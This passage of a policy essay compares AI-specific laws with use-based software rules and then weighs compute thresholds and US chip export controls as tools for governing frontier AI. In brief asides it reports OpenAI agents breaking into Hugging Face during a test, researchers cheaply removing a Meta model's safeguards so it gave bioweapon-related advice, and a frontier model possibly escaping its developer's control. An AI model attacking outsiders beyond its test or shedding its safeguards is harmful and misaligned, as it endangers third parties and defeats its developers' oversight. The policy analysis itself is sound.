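Of the 49 risky systems, 29 (59 per cent) were not AI, so the state's framework would not require agencies to assess them. They include a decision tree that helps to classify prison inmates, a tool for managing defendants who enter a drug court programme, and a system that can register births automatically. In the table, 40 per cent of the AI systems were risky (20 of 50), compared with 46 per cent of the others (29 of 63), so whether a system used AI was almost no help in predicting whether it met the state's test for risk.

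The ratings are not very reliable. A second researcher checked the risk ratings of 34 systems and agreed with the first on 18 of them, or 53 per cent. Choosing at random among the three possible answers would produce agreement about 33 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because one researcher thought the description too vague to judge. One answered yes and the other no in only four cases, three of which were chatbots with narrow jobs, such as planning tourist trips.

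The 50 systems left out of the table could also change the result. If they included ten risky AI systems and no risky conventional ones, AI would account for a narrow majority of the risky systems (30 of 59), but an AI-only law would still miss nearly half of them.

The study counted systems that posed a potential risk, a standard that is easy to meet. For example, the main researcher counted a program that pays motorists a rebate on road tolls, because it makes a decision that affects many people's money. Officials make the final decision in most of the systems, and some agencies may already check their conventional programs carefully. The list leaves out the police, local councils and private companies. The study is good evidence that the label "AI" is a poor guide to risk in government decisions, but it can't show whether the same is true of cars or chatbots.

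### Robodebt

Australia's best-known failure of automated government, the Robodebt scheme, used a rule that anyone could work out on paper. From 2015 to 2019 the scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. If a recipient did not supply old payslips or bank statements, the program divided the total by the number of fortnights and assumed that the person had earned the same amount in each.

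A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. While she is on the benefit, she correctly reports no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight.

Average income: 13 × 2,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

False overpayment: (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = $425 a fortnight

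False debt: 425 × 13 = $5,525

She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps years after her employer closed. Averaging income is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs.

In 2021, a federal judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

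Australia's Robodebt scheme used an averaging rule that was not learned from data, so it would fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI. The program in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did learn from data, so an AI-only law could cover it but not Robodebt.

A broader law might not have stopped Robodebt either. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful, but officials went ahead. A compulsory risk assessment would have helped only if somebody independent had read it or the department had been forced to publish it. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in general. The government accepted this recommendation and began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

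### The case for rules based on use

Arkoudas argues that regulation should start from a problem, because the same harm can come about in many ways. The law punishes stabbings rather than knife-making. Before lawmakers write a rule for a technology, he wants them to specify which right it would protect or which harm it would prevent, in what setting, at what cost, and with what possible side effects. He considers a single "FDA for algorithms" completely impractical, and he thinks the AI Act's risk levels don't fix this because they still apply across every field.

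The case for covering all software by its use is strongest for decisions about individuals. A bank can turn down loan applicants with a neural network, or with a table of points that a manager typed into a spreadsheet. The table could be just as unfair, and if a ban on discrimination covered only the neural network, the bank could avoid the ban by using the table instead. New York's regulators could investigate the Apple Card in 2019 without an AI law because fair-lending rules apply however a lender makes its decisions.

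Much of the software that predicts what people will do is also simpler than the public debate suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of such predictions, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression. If Bello y Villarino and colleagues read the Commission's guidelines correctly, much of this software would fall outside the AI Act, even when it helps decide whether someone goes to prison.

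In *The problem of AI ethics*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans applies the argument to Horizon, the Post Office accounting system. He points out that nobody responded to the scandal by calling for "Database Ethics" or a "SQL Regulator" (SQL is a database language). He blames the Post Office and Fujitsu for refusing to admit the bugs, and the courts for not testing the evidence. Likewise, nobody asked Microsoft to prevent another fraud like the one at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had an Excel spreadsheet with eight balance sheets.

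Evans also compares AI with cars. No single law or department deals with crash standards, teenagers driving drunk, city congestion and oil supplies, because these problems need different experts. The comparison is good, but it also supports some rules that apply regardless of use. Crash standards apply to a car whether its owner delivers pizzas or drives children to school, because the danger comes from the vehicle and is cheapest to reduce at the factory.

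Horizon also shows the limits of purely vertical rules. In all kinds of cases, English courts presumed that computers worked properly. Reforming that presumption would be a horizontal measure, but it would cover computer evidence in general rather than a particular technology such as SQL or AI. Evans is right that a database regulator would have been useless, but a lawmaker who looked only at the postal sector would have missed the presumption.

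The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* makes the same case from history. American tax officials began using computers to choose which returns to audit in 1962, the Navy's Aegis weapons system entered service in 1983, and the FICO credit score appeared in 1989. The article concludes that AI differs from these earlier systems "in degree, but not in kind". This is persuasive for credit scores and tax audits, but less so for an agent that can write its own programs and choose its own route to a goal.

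### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government already has rules for automated decisions that apply whether or not a program counts as AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover everything from fixed rules and regression to generative AI. They apply when a system makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. They therefore cover a program that only summarises a client's file for the official who decides, but not an email spam filter, however advanced.

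The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before it starts using a system. The department must publish the results and update them when the system changes. It must also tell people in advance that automation will play a part in the decision. The questionnaire assigns the system one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. At the top two levels, for example, a person must make the final decision.

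The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that adding safeguards does not lower a system's level. This is sensible, because otherwise a department could avoid the strict duties by promising to be careful. In June 2025 the government strengthened the requirements for testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

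The directive is an internal policy for about 97 federal institutions, so it does not cover private companies. It also exempts national security systems, the Canada Revenue Agency, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed. The exemption for the Canada Revenue Agency is large because the agency pays family benefits as well as collecting tax, and it could build a system like Robodebt without having to follow the directive.

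Programs that only automate calculations or apply clear criteria from legislation are also exempt. That is reasonable for a program that checks whether an applicant is over 18, but Robodebt is a harder case. Its averaging rule should fall under the directive, because no legislation authorised it and it replaced an official's judgement about what somebody had earned. But a department that wrongly believed averaging was lawful could treat the program as a calculation and exempt it. Departments decide this themselves, although under the guide they should consult their lawyers when they are unsure whether a decision is administrative.

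A government that copied the directive could close this gap by requiring departments to publish a short list of the programs they had exempted, with reasons. Welfare lawyers could then notice an unlawful calculation.

### Risks that arise before anyone uses the system

Rules based on use do not cover harm that software causes outside a regulated use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, no aviation, medical or banking regulator would have had a reason to inspect the test, because the agents were not being used in those fields. Laws against hacking cover unauthorised access, but they mostly punish people who intended it, after it has happened.

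Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments should regulate AI during research and development as well as in particular uses. They give several reasons:

- Some risks come with the technology itself, so developers have to reduce them while they design and train a system.
- Nobody can make sure that people will use a general-purpose system only as its developer intended, or supervise every product that others build on it.
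- Separate laws for every possible harm would be slow to write and would leave gaps.
- A review of new systems could catch dangers that lawmakers had not predicted.

Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which MIT researchers used a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus to release it. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues accept that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment is still a problem for rules based on use, because once a company has published a model, someone can misuse it at home without holding a licence that a regulator could revoke.

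Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI. A law that made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA would stop a dangerous order whether the customer had learned the method from a chatbot or a library book. This is a strong argument for screening, but it doesn't settle whether developers should also have to test their models, because screening can fail and AI could increase the number of people who try to get past it.

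Some of the risks that Arbel and colleagues call inherent in AI are not specific to it. They write that sorting people by historical data inherently leads to discrimination, but an ordinary points table based on past loans can discriminate in the same way. Investigators also found no sex discrimination in the case of the Apple Card. Arbel and colleagues also appeal to efficiency. One review can replace many laws, but it will waste effort on harmless systems if it covers every program that plays chess or sorts holiday photographs.

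The case for singling out AI is much stronger for general-purpose models than for AI in general. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and the same model may later be used to write legal letters, help nurses and look for security flaws. If the law covered software only by its use, dozens of sector regulators would each have to find a model's dangerous tendency in products whose makers cannot see how it was trained. A duty on the developer could deal with the problem once. The EU's AI Act has put duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter duties for models above a compute threshold.

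Arbel and colleagues say legislatures can adopt these rules and still pass narrower laws, such as laws against AI fraud or discrimination. Much of their disagreement with Arkoudas is about whether the narrower laws are enough.

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch argues that machine learning makes it harder for an injured person to prove negligence or discrimination, mainly because developers often can't predict what a system will do or explain it afterwards. As a compromise, he proposes adding a few low-cost procedural duties to existing liability and discrimination law, such as keeping good documentation and making clear who is responsible, instead of creating a large new system.

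This would help someone harmed by an AI hiring tool who needs evidence in court. It would do less about a model that misbehaves during testing, because records prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI did not act on the warning signs it had before the Hugging Face attack.

A law that covers a broad category of software can weaken protection as easily as extend it. Herbosch also considers a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the House passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 to 1 that July. The ban covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it could have blocked state rules on quite ordinary software.

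### The software law that already exists

Aviation regulators set requirements for software according to what would happen if it failed. Under the DO-178C guidelines, engineers assign software to one of five levels. If a failure could cause a catastrophe, they must meet 71 objectives, including very thorough tests of the program's decisions. If a failure would not affect safety, they do not have to meet any. The same approach can apply to a trained model, although engineers still need better ways to show that it meets its requirements.

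The levels are useful only if someone judges the danger correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. Strict rules existed for the most dangerous failures, but Boeing's rating kept MCAS from getting the closest scrutiny.

Medical regulators also set requirements by risk. In the United States, the makers of many devices must satisfy the FDA before selling them, whether or not the software uses AI. AI devices were difficult to regulate this way because retraining can alter a system that the FDA has already reviewed. Since 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The law covers devices in general, and the FDA has issued guidance on how to use it for AI. The FDA, which regulates a particular sector, has thus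 adapted to AI without a separate AI law.

But medical regulation has gaps too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that hospitals adopted without an FDA review. The program, made by the health software company Epic, was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

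Several European Union laws apply to software whether or not it uses AI. The data protection law, in effect since 2018, restricts decisions that a program makes on its own if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Newer laws cover security and compensation.

| EU law | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected hardware and software products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
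| Revised Product Liability Directive | Injury and damage caused by defective products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | AI in listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and in some regulated products | Listed uses from 2 December 2027, products from 2 August 2028 |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design products securely and fix flaws for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. They must already warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. The Act does not apply to medical devices, cars or certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules. The Act deals with security, so it would not have required anyone to correct Horizon's false shortfalls.

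Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a phone app calculates the wrong insulin dose, the same test applies whether a programmer wrote the faulty rule or a model learned it. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. This presumption is particularly helpful with AI, though it could also help the victim of a very complicated conventional program.

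The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a European victim of something like Robodebt would have to rely on other law unless the debt had made her ill. It also excludes free software developed outside a business. The 1985 product liability law continues to apply to products on the market by 9 December 2026, so claims under the new directive will take time to appear.

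The new liability rules will start about a year before the AI Act's first high-risk duties, and most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties will start nine days after those high-risk duties. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. Until they take effect, people harmed by AI in hiring or benefits decisions will have to rely on general law, such as data protection and discrimination rules.

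### Resilience and better information

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They accept that it may be transformative and will need regulation. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it.

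They want governments to reduce uncertainty by paying for research into questions that tests of models don't answer, such as how criminals actually use AI. They also want governments to require more reporting of how people use AI and how it fails, and to tell researchers which evidence would be useful. When officials compare policies, they should count what they would learn from each one as a benefit. A requirement to report accidents, for example, has some value even if it prevents none in its first year.

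For resilience, they recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and help for the people who defend computer networks. They also want to protect institutions such as a free press, which would be worth doing whatever happens with AI. Many of these measures would also help with conventional software failures. A hospital that can keep working on paper for two days will cope better with an AI-assisted attack or another faulty update like CrowdStrike's.

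They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that, as costs fall, governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce the restrictions. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them, just as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. They are also wary of laws that classify a whole field as high-risk, because a program that reads scanned forms in a benefits office is much less dangerous than one that decides who gets the benefits.

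Some of their advice depends on their forecast. They admit that more competition and openly published models would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend such measures "cautiously" and say governments should be ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, so a policy of open publication is much harder to reverse than a research grant or a reporting rule.

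They also expected automated searches for security flaws to favour defenders. That expectation fits Firefox better than old hospital machines and water pumps, which get fixes slowly. Making those systems resilient requires somebody to pay for replacements and staff, which would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped.

### Which rules reach which risks?

Governments can combine these rules. Rules on decisions about people should cover every kind of program, because the New South Wales study and Robodebt show how much an AI-only law can miss. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also need some specific rules, because part of the danger arises before any sector regulator has a product to inspect. The case for a special law on every smaller AI system is weaker, provided existing regulators have the power and staff to do their jobs. The table shows what each kind of rule could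 cover if governments enforced it.

| Risk | AI-specific law | Rules based on use | Software security law | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False debts from a written rule | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Discrimination by a trained hiring tool | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Errors in aircraft or medical software | Only if it uses AI | Yes | No | Yes, after injury |
| Security flaw in a connected household device | Only if it uses AI | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, after damage |
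| AI agent attacks outsiders during testing | Yes | No | Only the flaws it exploits | Rarely |
| Criminal misuse of a published general-purpose model | Partly | Partly, for example by DNA screening | Only the flaws criminals exploit | Rarely |

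## Is compute the main lasting means of control that is specific to AI?

Liability law, security law and rules for particular uses can cover any program, whether or not it learned from data. Training a frontier model, unlike building almost any other software, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that are visible from the street and use as much electricity as a town. Looking for large data centres would not have uncovered MCAS or Horizon. Many researchers and officials therefore want to govern frontier AI through its computing power, or compute. This leads easily to the claim that compute is the main lasting means of control specific to AI, because the other rules either cover all software or depend on knowledge that anyone can copy.

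### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Developers make a model from data, algorithms and compute, and they need skilled people to combine them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties:

- Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, one of Nvidia's chips for AI, draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
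- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known maximum speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

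The table gives the ratings that Sastry and colleagues assign to each ingredient and to the finished model. They are judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

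Some history supports the low ratings for algorithms. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed, because a published idea is easy to copy.

Detecting a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. Most large data centres hold ordinary hardware, and a satellite image can't show whether one is training an AI model or storing a bank's records. Regulators would need the owners to report on their customers, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. Sastry and colleagues discuss such reports and more drastic ideas, such as chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator renews their digital licence. They warn that a hacker could use the same mechanism to switch off other people's computers, and that central control of compute could entrench authoritarian governments.

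They also argue that controlling compute would not be enough. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed about a hundredth of the training compute of models like GPT-4. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. They argue that rules on how people use AI are not enough either. Someone can run a copy of a model on relatively few chips, so regulators can't find every copy. A model can also do damage before any customer has used it, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

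Several of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this "healthy". Rules that only the richest developers can afford to follow might protect those developers from competition, though rules that apply only above a very high level of compute would burden OpenAI before smaller developers.

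### A sceptic who arrived at hardware

People can favour controls on hardware without fearing superintelligence. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, set out to refute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI system might improve itself so quickly that it would end up controlling the world. Bostrom's model of this "intelligence explosion" is simple:

Growth in intelligence = effort spent on improvement ÷ difficulty of improvement

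If a system puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself, and improvement stays equally difficult, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that the difficulty may grow too, since a system would probably make the easy discoveries first. If doubling the system's intelligence doubles both its effort and the difficulty, its intelligence grows at a steady rate instead of exponentially.

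He then looks at prediction, which he considers part of any kind of intelligence. A system that updates its beliefs from evidence can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its accuracy can't go beyond perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions before it sees any evidence, and its data must come from the outside world. A system that could only rewrite its own code would therefore run out of improvements and need more chips and data. Benthall concludes that regulators of "generic computing hardware and data storage" may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

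The limits Benthall describes are real, but he doesn't say how far away they are. A program that wastes 99 per cent of its hardware's capacity can become a hundred times faster before it reaches the limit, and that might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Benthall admits that his argument is not decisive. A reader in an online discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* went further, taking the call for control of hardware as a sign that Benthall knew he had not refuted Bostrom. That seems unfair, because Benthall expects many systems to compete for computing resources, and governments might want to influence that competition even if no single system could win it.

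However, his proposal fits poorly with the claim about AI-specific control. Generic hardware and storage also run online games, payrolls and hospital records, so a regulator who rationed them would be regulating nearly everything that uses computers. Sastry and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding small-scale AI compute and all non-AI computing.

### Counting the operations

Laws that use training compute measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The usual estimate for a language model is:

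Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change, which makes six operations in all. A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need:

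6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A model of the same total size that used 100 billion parameters per token would need a tenth as much compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference has legal consequences because the main thresholds lie on either side of that figure.

| Law | Compute threshold | Main consequences |
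|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", so the developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish a transparency report, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
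| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties, also with a revenue test for the largest developers |

The dense model would exceed all three thresholds, and the other model would exceed only the European one. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses none.

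Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The AI Act also counts compute that developers use to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model, and California includes later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for further training. Pre-training alone would leave the model below California's threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above it. Further training used to be a small share of training compute, but the developers of today's agents use a lot of compute to have models attempt tasks and learn from the results, so it now matters whether a threshold counts it.

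*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold only as a filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. A threshold suits this purpose because developers can estimate training compute before they start, regulators can check it afterwards, and universities and small companies fall far below the cutoff. But the number of operations is a poor predictor of what a particular model will do.

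### Export controls in December 2026

Export controls are meant for developers that a government can't reach with its laws, and so can't subject to thresholds. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By November 2026 exporters needed licences to send them to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries, wherever the chips were going.

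The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allows case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The seller must certify that American orders will not suffer and that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American users. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must check samples of the chips. None of these conditions requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities. Few chips may be going to China by this route, since Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

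Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could still rent them in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop people from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or the other restricted countries. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

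The limit covers linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by spreading work over several connected buildings. It can also apply to chips that left the United States years ago. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), their owner needs a new authorisation to start renting them to a Chinese company on this scale. Data centres already serving such companies had 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

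The same rule abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed a special export control on the weights of advanced models. Export law therefore still places special controls on the chips, but no longer on the models developers train with them.

Congress may soon tighten the controls. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills. The Chip Security Act would target smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of exports, and the Match Act would make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, but Congress had not yet passed it. Lau, Frame and colleagues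 (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that part of the pressure came from allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped provide restricted chips to China.

The committee version of the Chip Security Act from March 2026 would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. This could be software that checks a chip's location or periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or the buyer can move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. The bill's search for a way to track chips suggests that officials can't already tell where each one is. Chips are easy to hide in a crate, though a working cluster of 20,000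 is hard to hide.

### How quickly a threshold ages

A fixed number of operations yields more capability every year, because developers find better designs, training methods and data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in predicting text had halved every eight months. Their 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about four times a year. These figures are all uncertain, because the leading companies publish little about their methods and a model's skill at predicting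 text is only loosely related to what it can do.

Suppose a certain capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency triples every year, then after four years it will take:

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At six times a year, which is slightly above Epoch's range, it will take:

10²⁶ ÷ 6⁴ ≈ 7.7 × 10²² FLOP

A foreign data centre can rent 750 H100 chips to a Chinese company without triggering the November export rule. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, together they would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ a second.

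| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after four years | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |
| 1.8 times | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | About a year |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Seven weeks |
| 4 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | Two weeks |
| 6 times | 7.7 × 10²² | Three days |

Even at the slowest of these rates, in four years developers could match a model that barely exceeds California's threshold today while staying below the European threshold. Chips also improve, and Sastry and colleagues report that the computing a dollar buys has doubled every two to two and a half years. If it doubles every two years and efficiency triples every year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $300,000 in four years.

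The table may overstate how fast small developers can progress. In 2025, researchers at MIT found that most of the efficiency gains they could explain since 2012 came from changes that help most at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models. A group with 750 chips might therefore not get the full threefold yearly gain measured on much larger clusters.

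*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in Dean Ball's policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that compute is a poor basis for regulation because developers are always trying to use less of it. Banks generally still want to grow even though American law applies stricter rules to large ones, whereas AI companies would cut compute even without regulation because it is a cost. Lawmakers therefore have two unattractive options. They can keep raising the threshold and cover only a few giants while smaller companies reach the same capabilities below it, or they can leave it unchanged and eventually cover much of the industry.

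The dilemma is real, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The article cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and the formula above shows that a smaller model can still take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on more text. At the frontier, developers have tended to use efficiency gains for bigger training runs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, while efficiency improved rapidly.

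The article also argues that rules for the largest companies would probably add little, because those companies already take safety seriously. That reason became less convincing when OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after a security alert.

### What a training threshold misses

A developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute when it works. Suppose an agent succeeds at breaking into a certain type of server in 10 per cent of attempts. If 30 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

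1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

Running 30 copies of an agent doesn't change its training compute, so it brings the agent no nearer to any training threshold. Running many copies works best when success is easy to recognise, as with a break-in, and much less well for tasks such as drug design, where checking each attempt may take months. Export controls handle the use of many copies better than training thresholds do, because the 12-million-unit limit counts the chips a customer can use for any purpose, and 30 copies need more chips than one. But a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, too few for an inspector to notice.

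Distributed training makes large runs harder to find. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them in one place. Researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, which would let a developer use several modest data centres in different countries. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. The run showed that the method works, but not that anyone could secretly train a frontier model with it, which would still require obtaining all the chips.

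Distillation is cheaper. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's skill without repeating its training. If the small model has 30 billion parameters and the stronger one writes 10 billion tokens for it to study, this extra training takes:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

California's threshold is more than 50,000 times higher. The small model won't match the model it was distilled from at everything, but it may be good enough at the one task a criminal needs. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some models distilled from frontier models, but only if the compute cost more than $5 million, so it would not cover a model as cheap as this one.

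Once a developer publishes a model's weights, controls on training compute can no longer limit who uses that model. The MIT researchers who removed a Meta model's safeguards spent $200, while Meta had used millions of dollars' worth of computing to train it. Developers can also combine published models into a better one with almost no further training, as the Japanese company Sakana AI did in 2024, though nobody then knew how widely its method would work.

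### What a delay is worth

Sastry and colleagues anticipate the objection about efficiency. They argue that although each capability takes less compute over time, the most capable model of the day still takes the most, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. If efficiency triples every year and the leading developer also uses four times as much compute each year, its effective compute grows 12-fold annually, while that of a rival with a fixed number of chips only triples. The rival reaches the leader's old capabilities after some years, but by then the leader is even further ahead. Regulators who monitor the biggest users of compute will therefore usually be watching the developers who are about to produce new capabilities.

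Controlling compute is more useful for preventing a developer from losing control of a very capable model than for stopping criminals from using AI to shut down hospitals. The first model capable enough to escape its developer's control will probably appear at the frontier, where regulators can see who is training it. Criminals only need a model that is good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist elsewhere, and they will eventually get one.

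For dangers of the second sort, control of compute can buy time. The delay before a group with less compute can reproduce today's best model is roughly:

Years of delay = log(today's frontier compute ÷ the group's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

| The group's compute | Gain of 1.8 times a year | 3 times | 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of the frontier | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
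| A thousandth of the frontier | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

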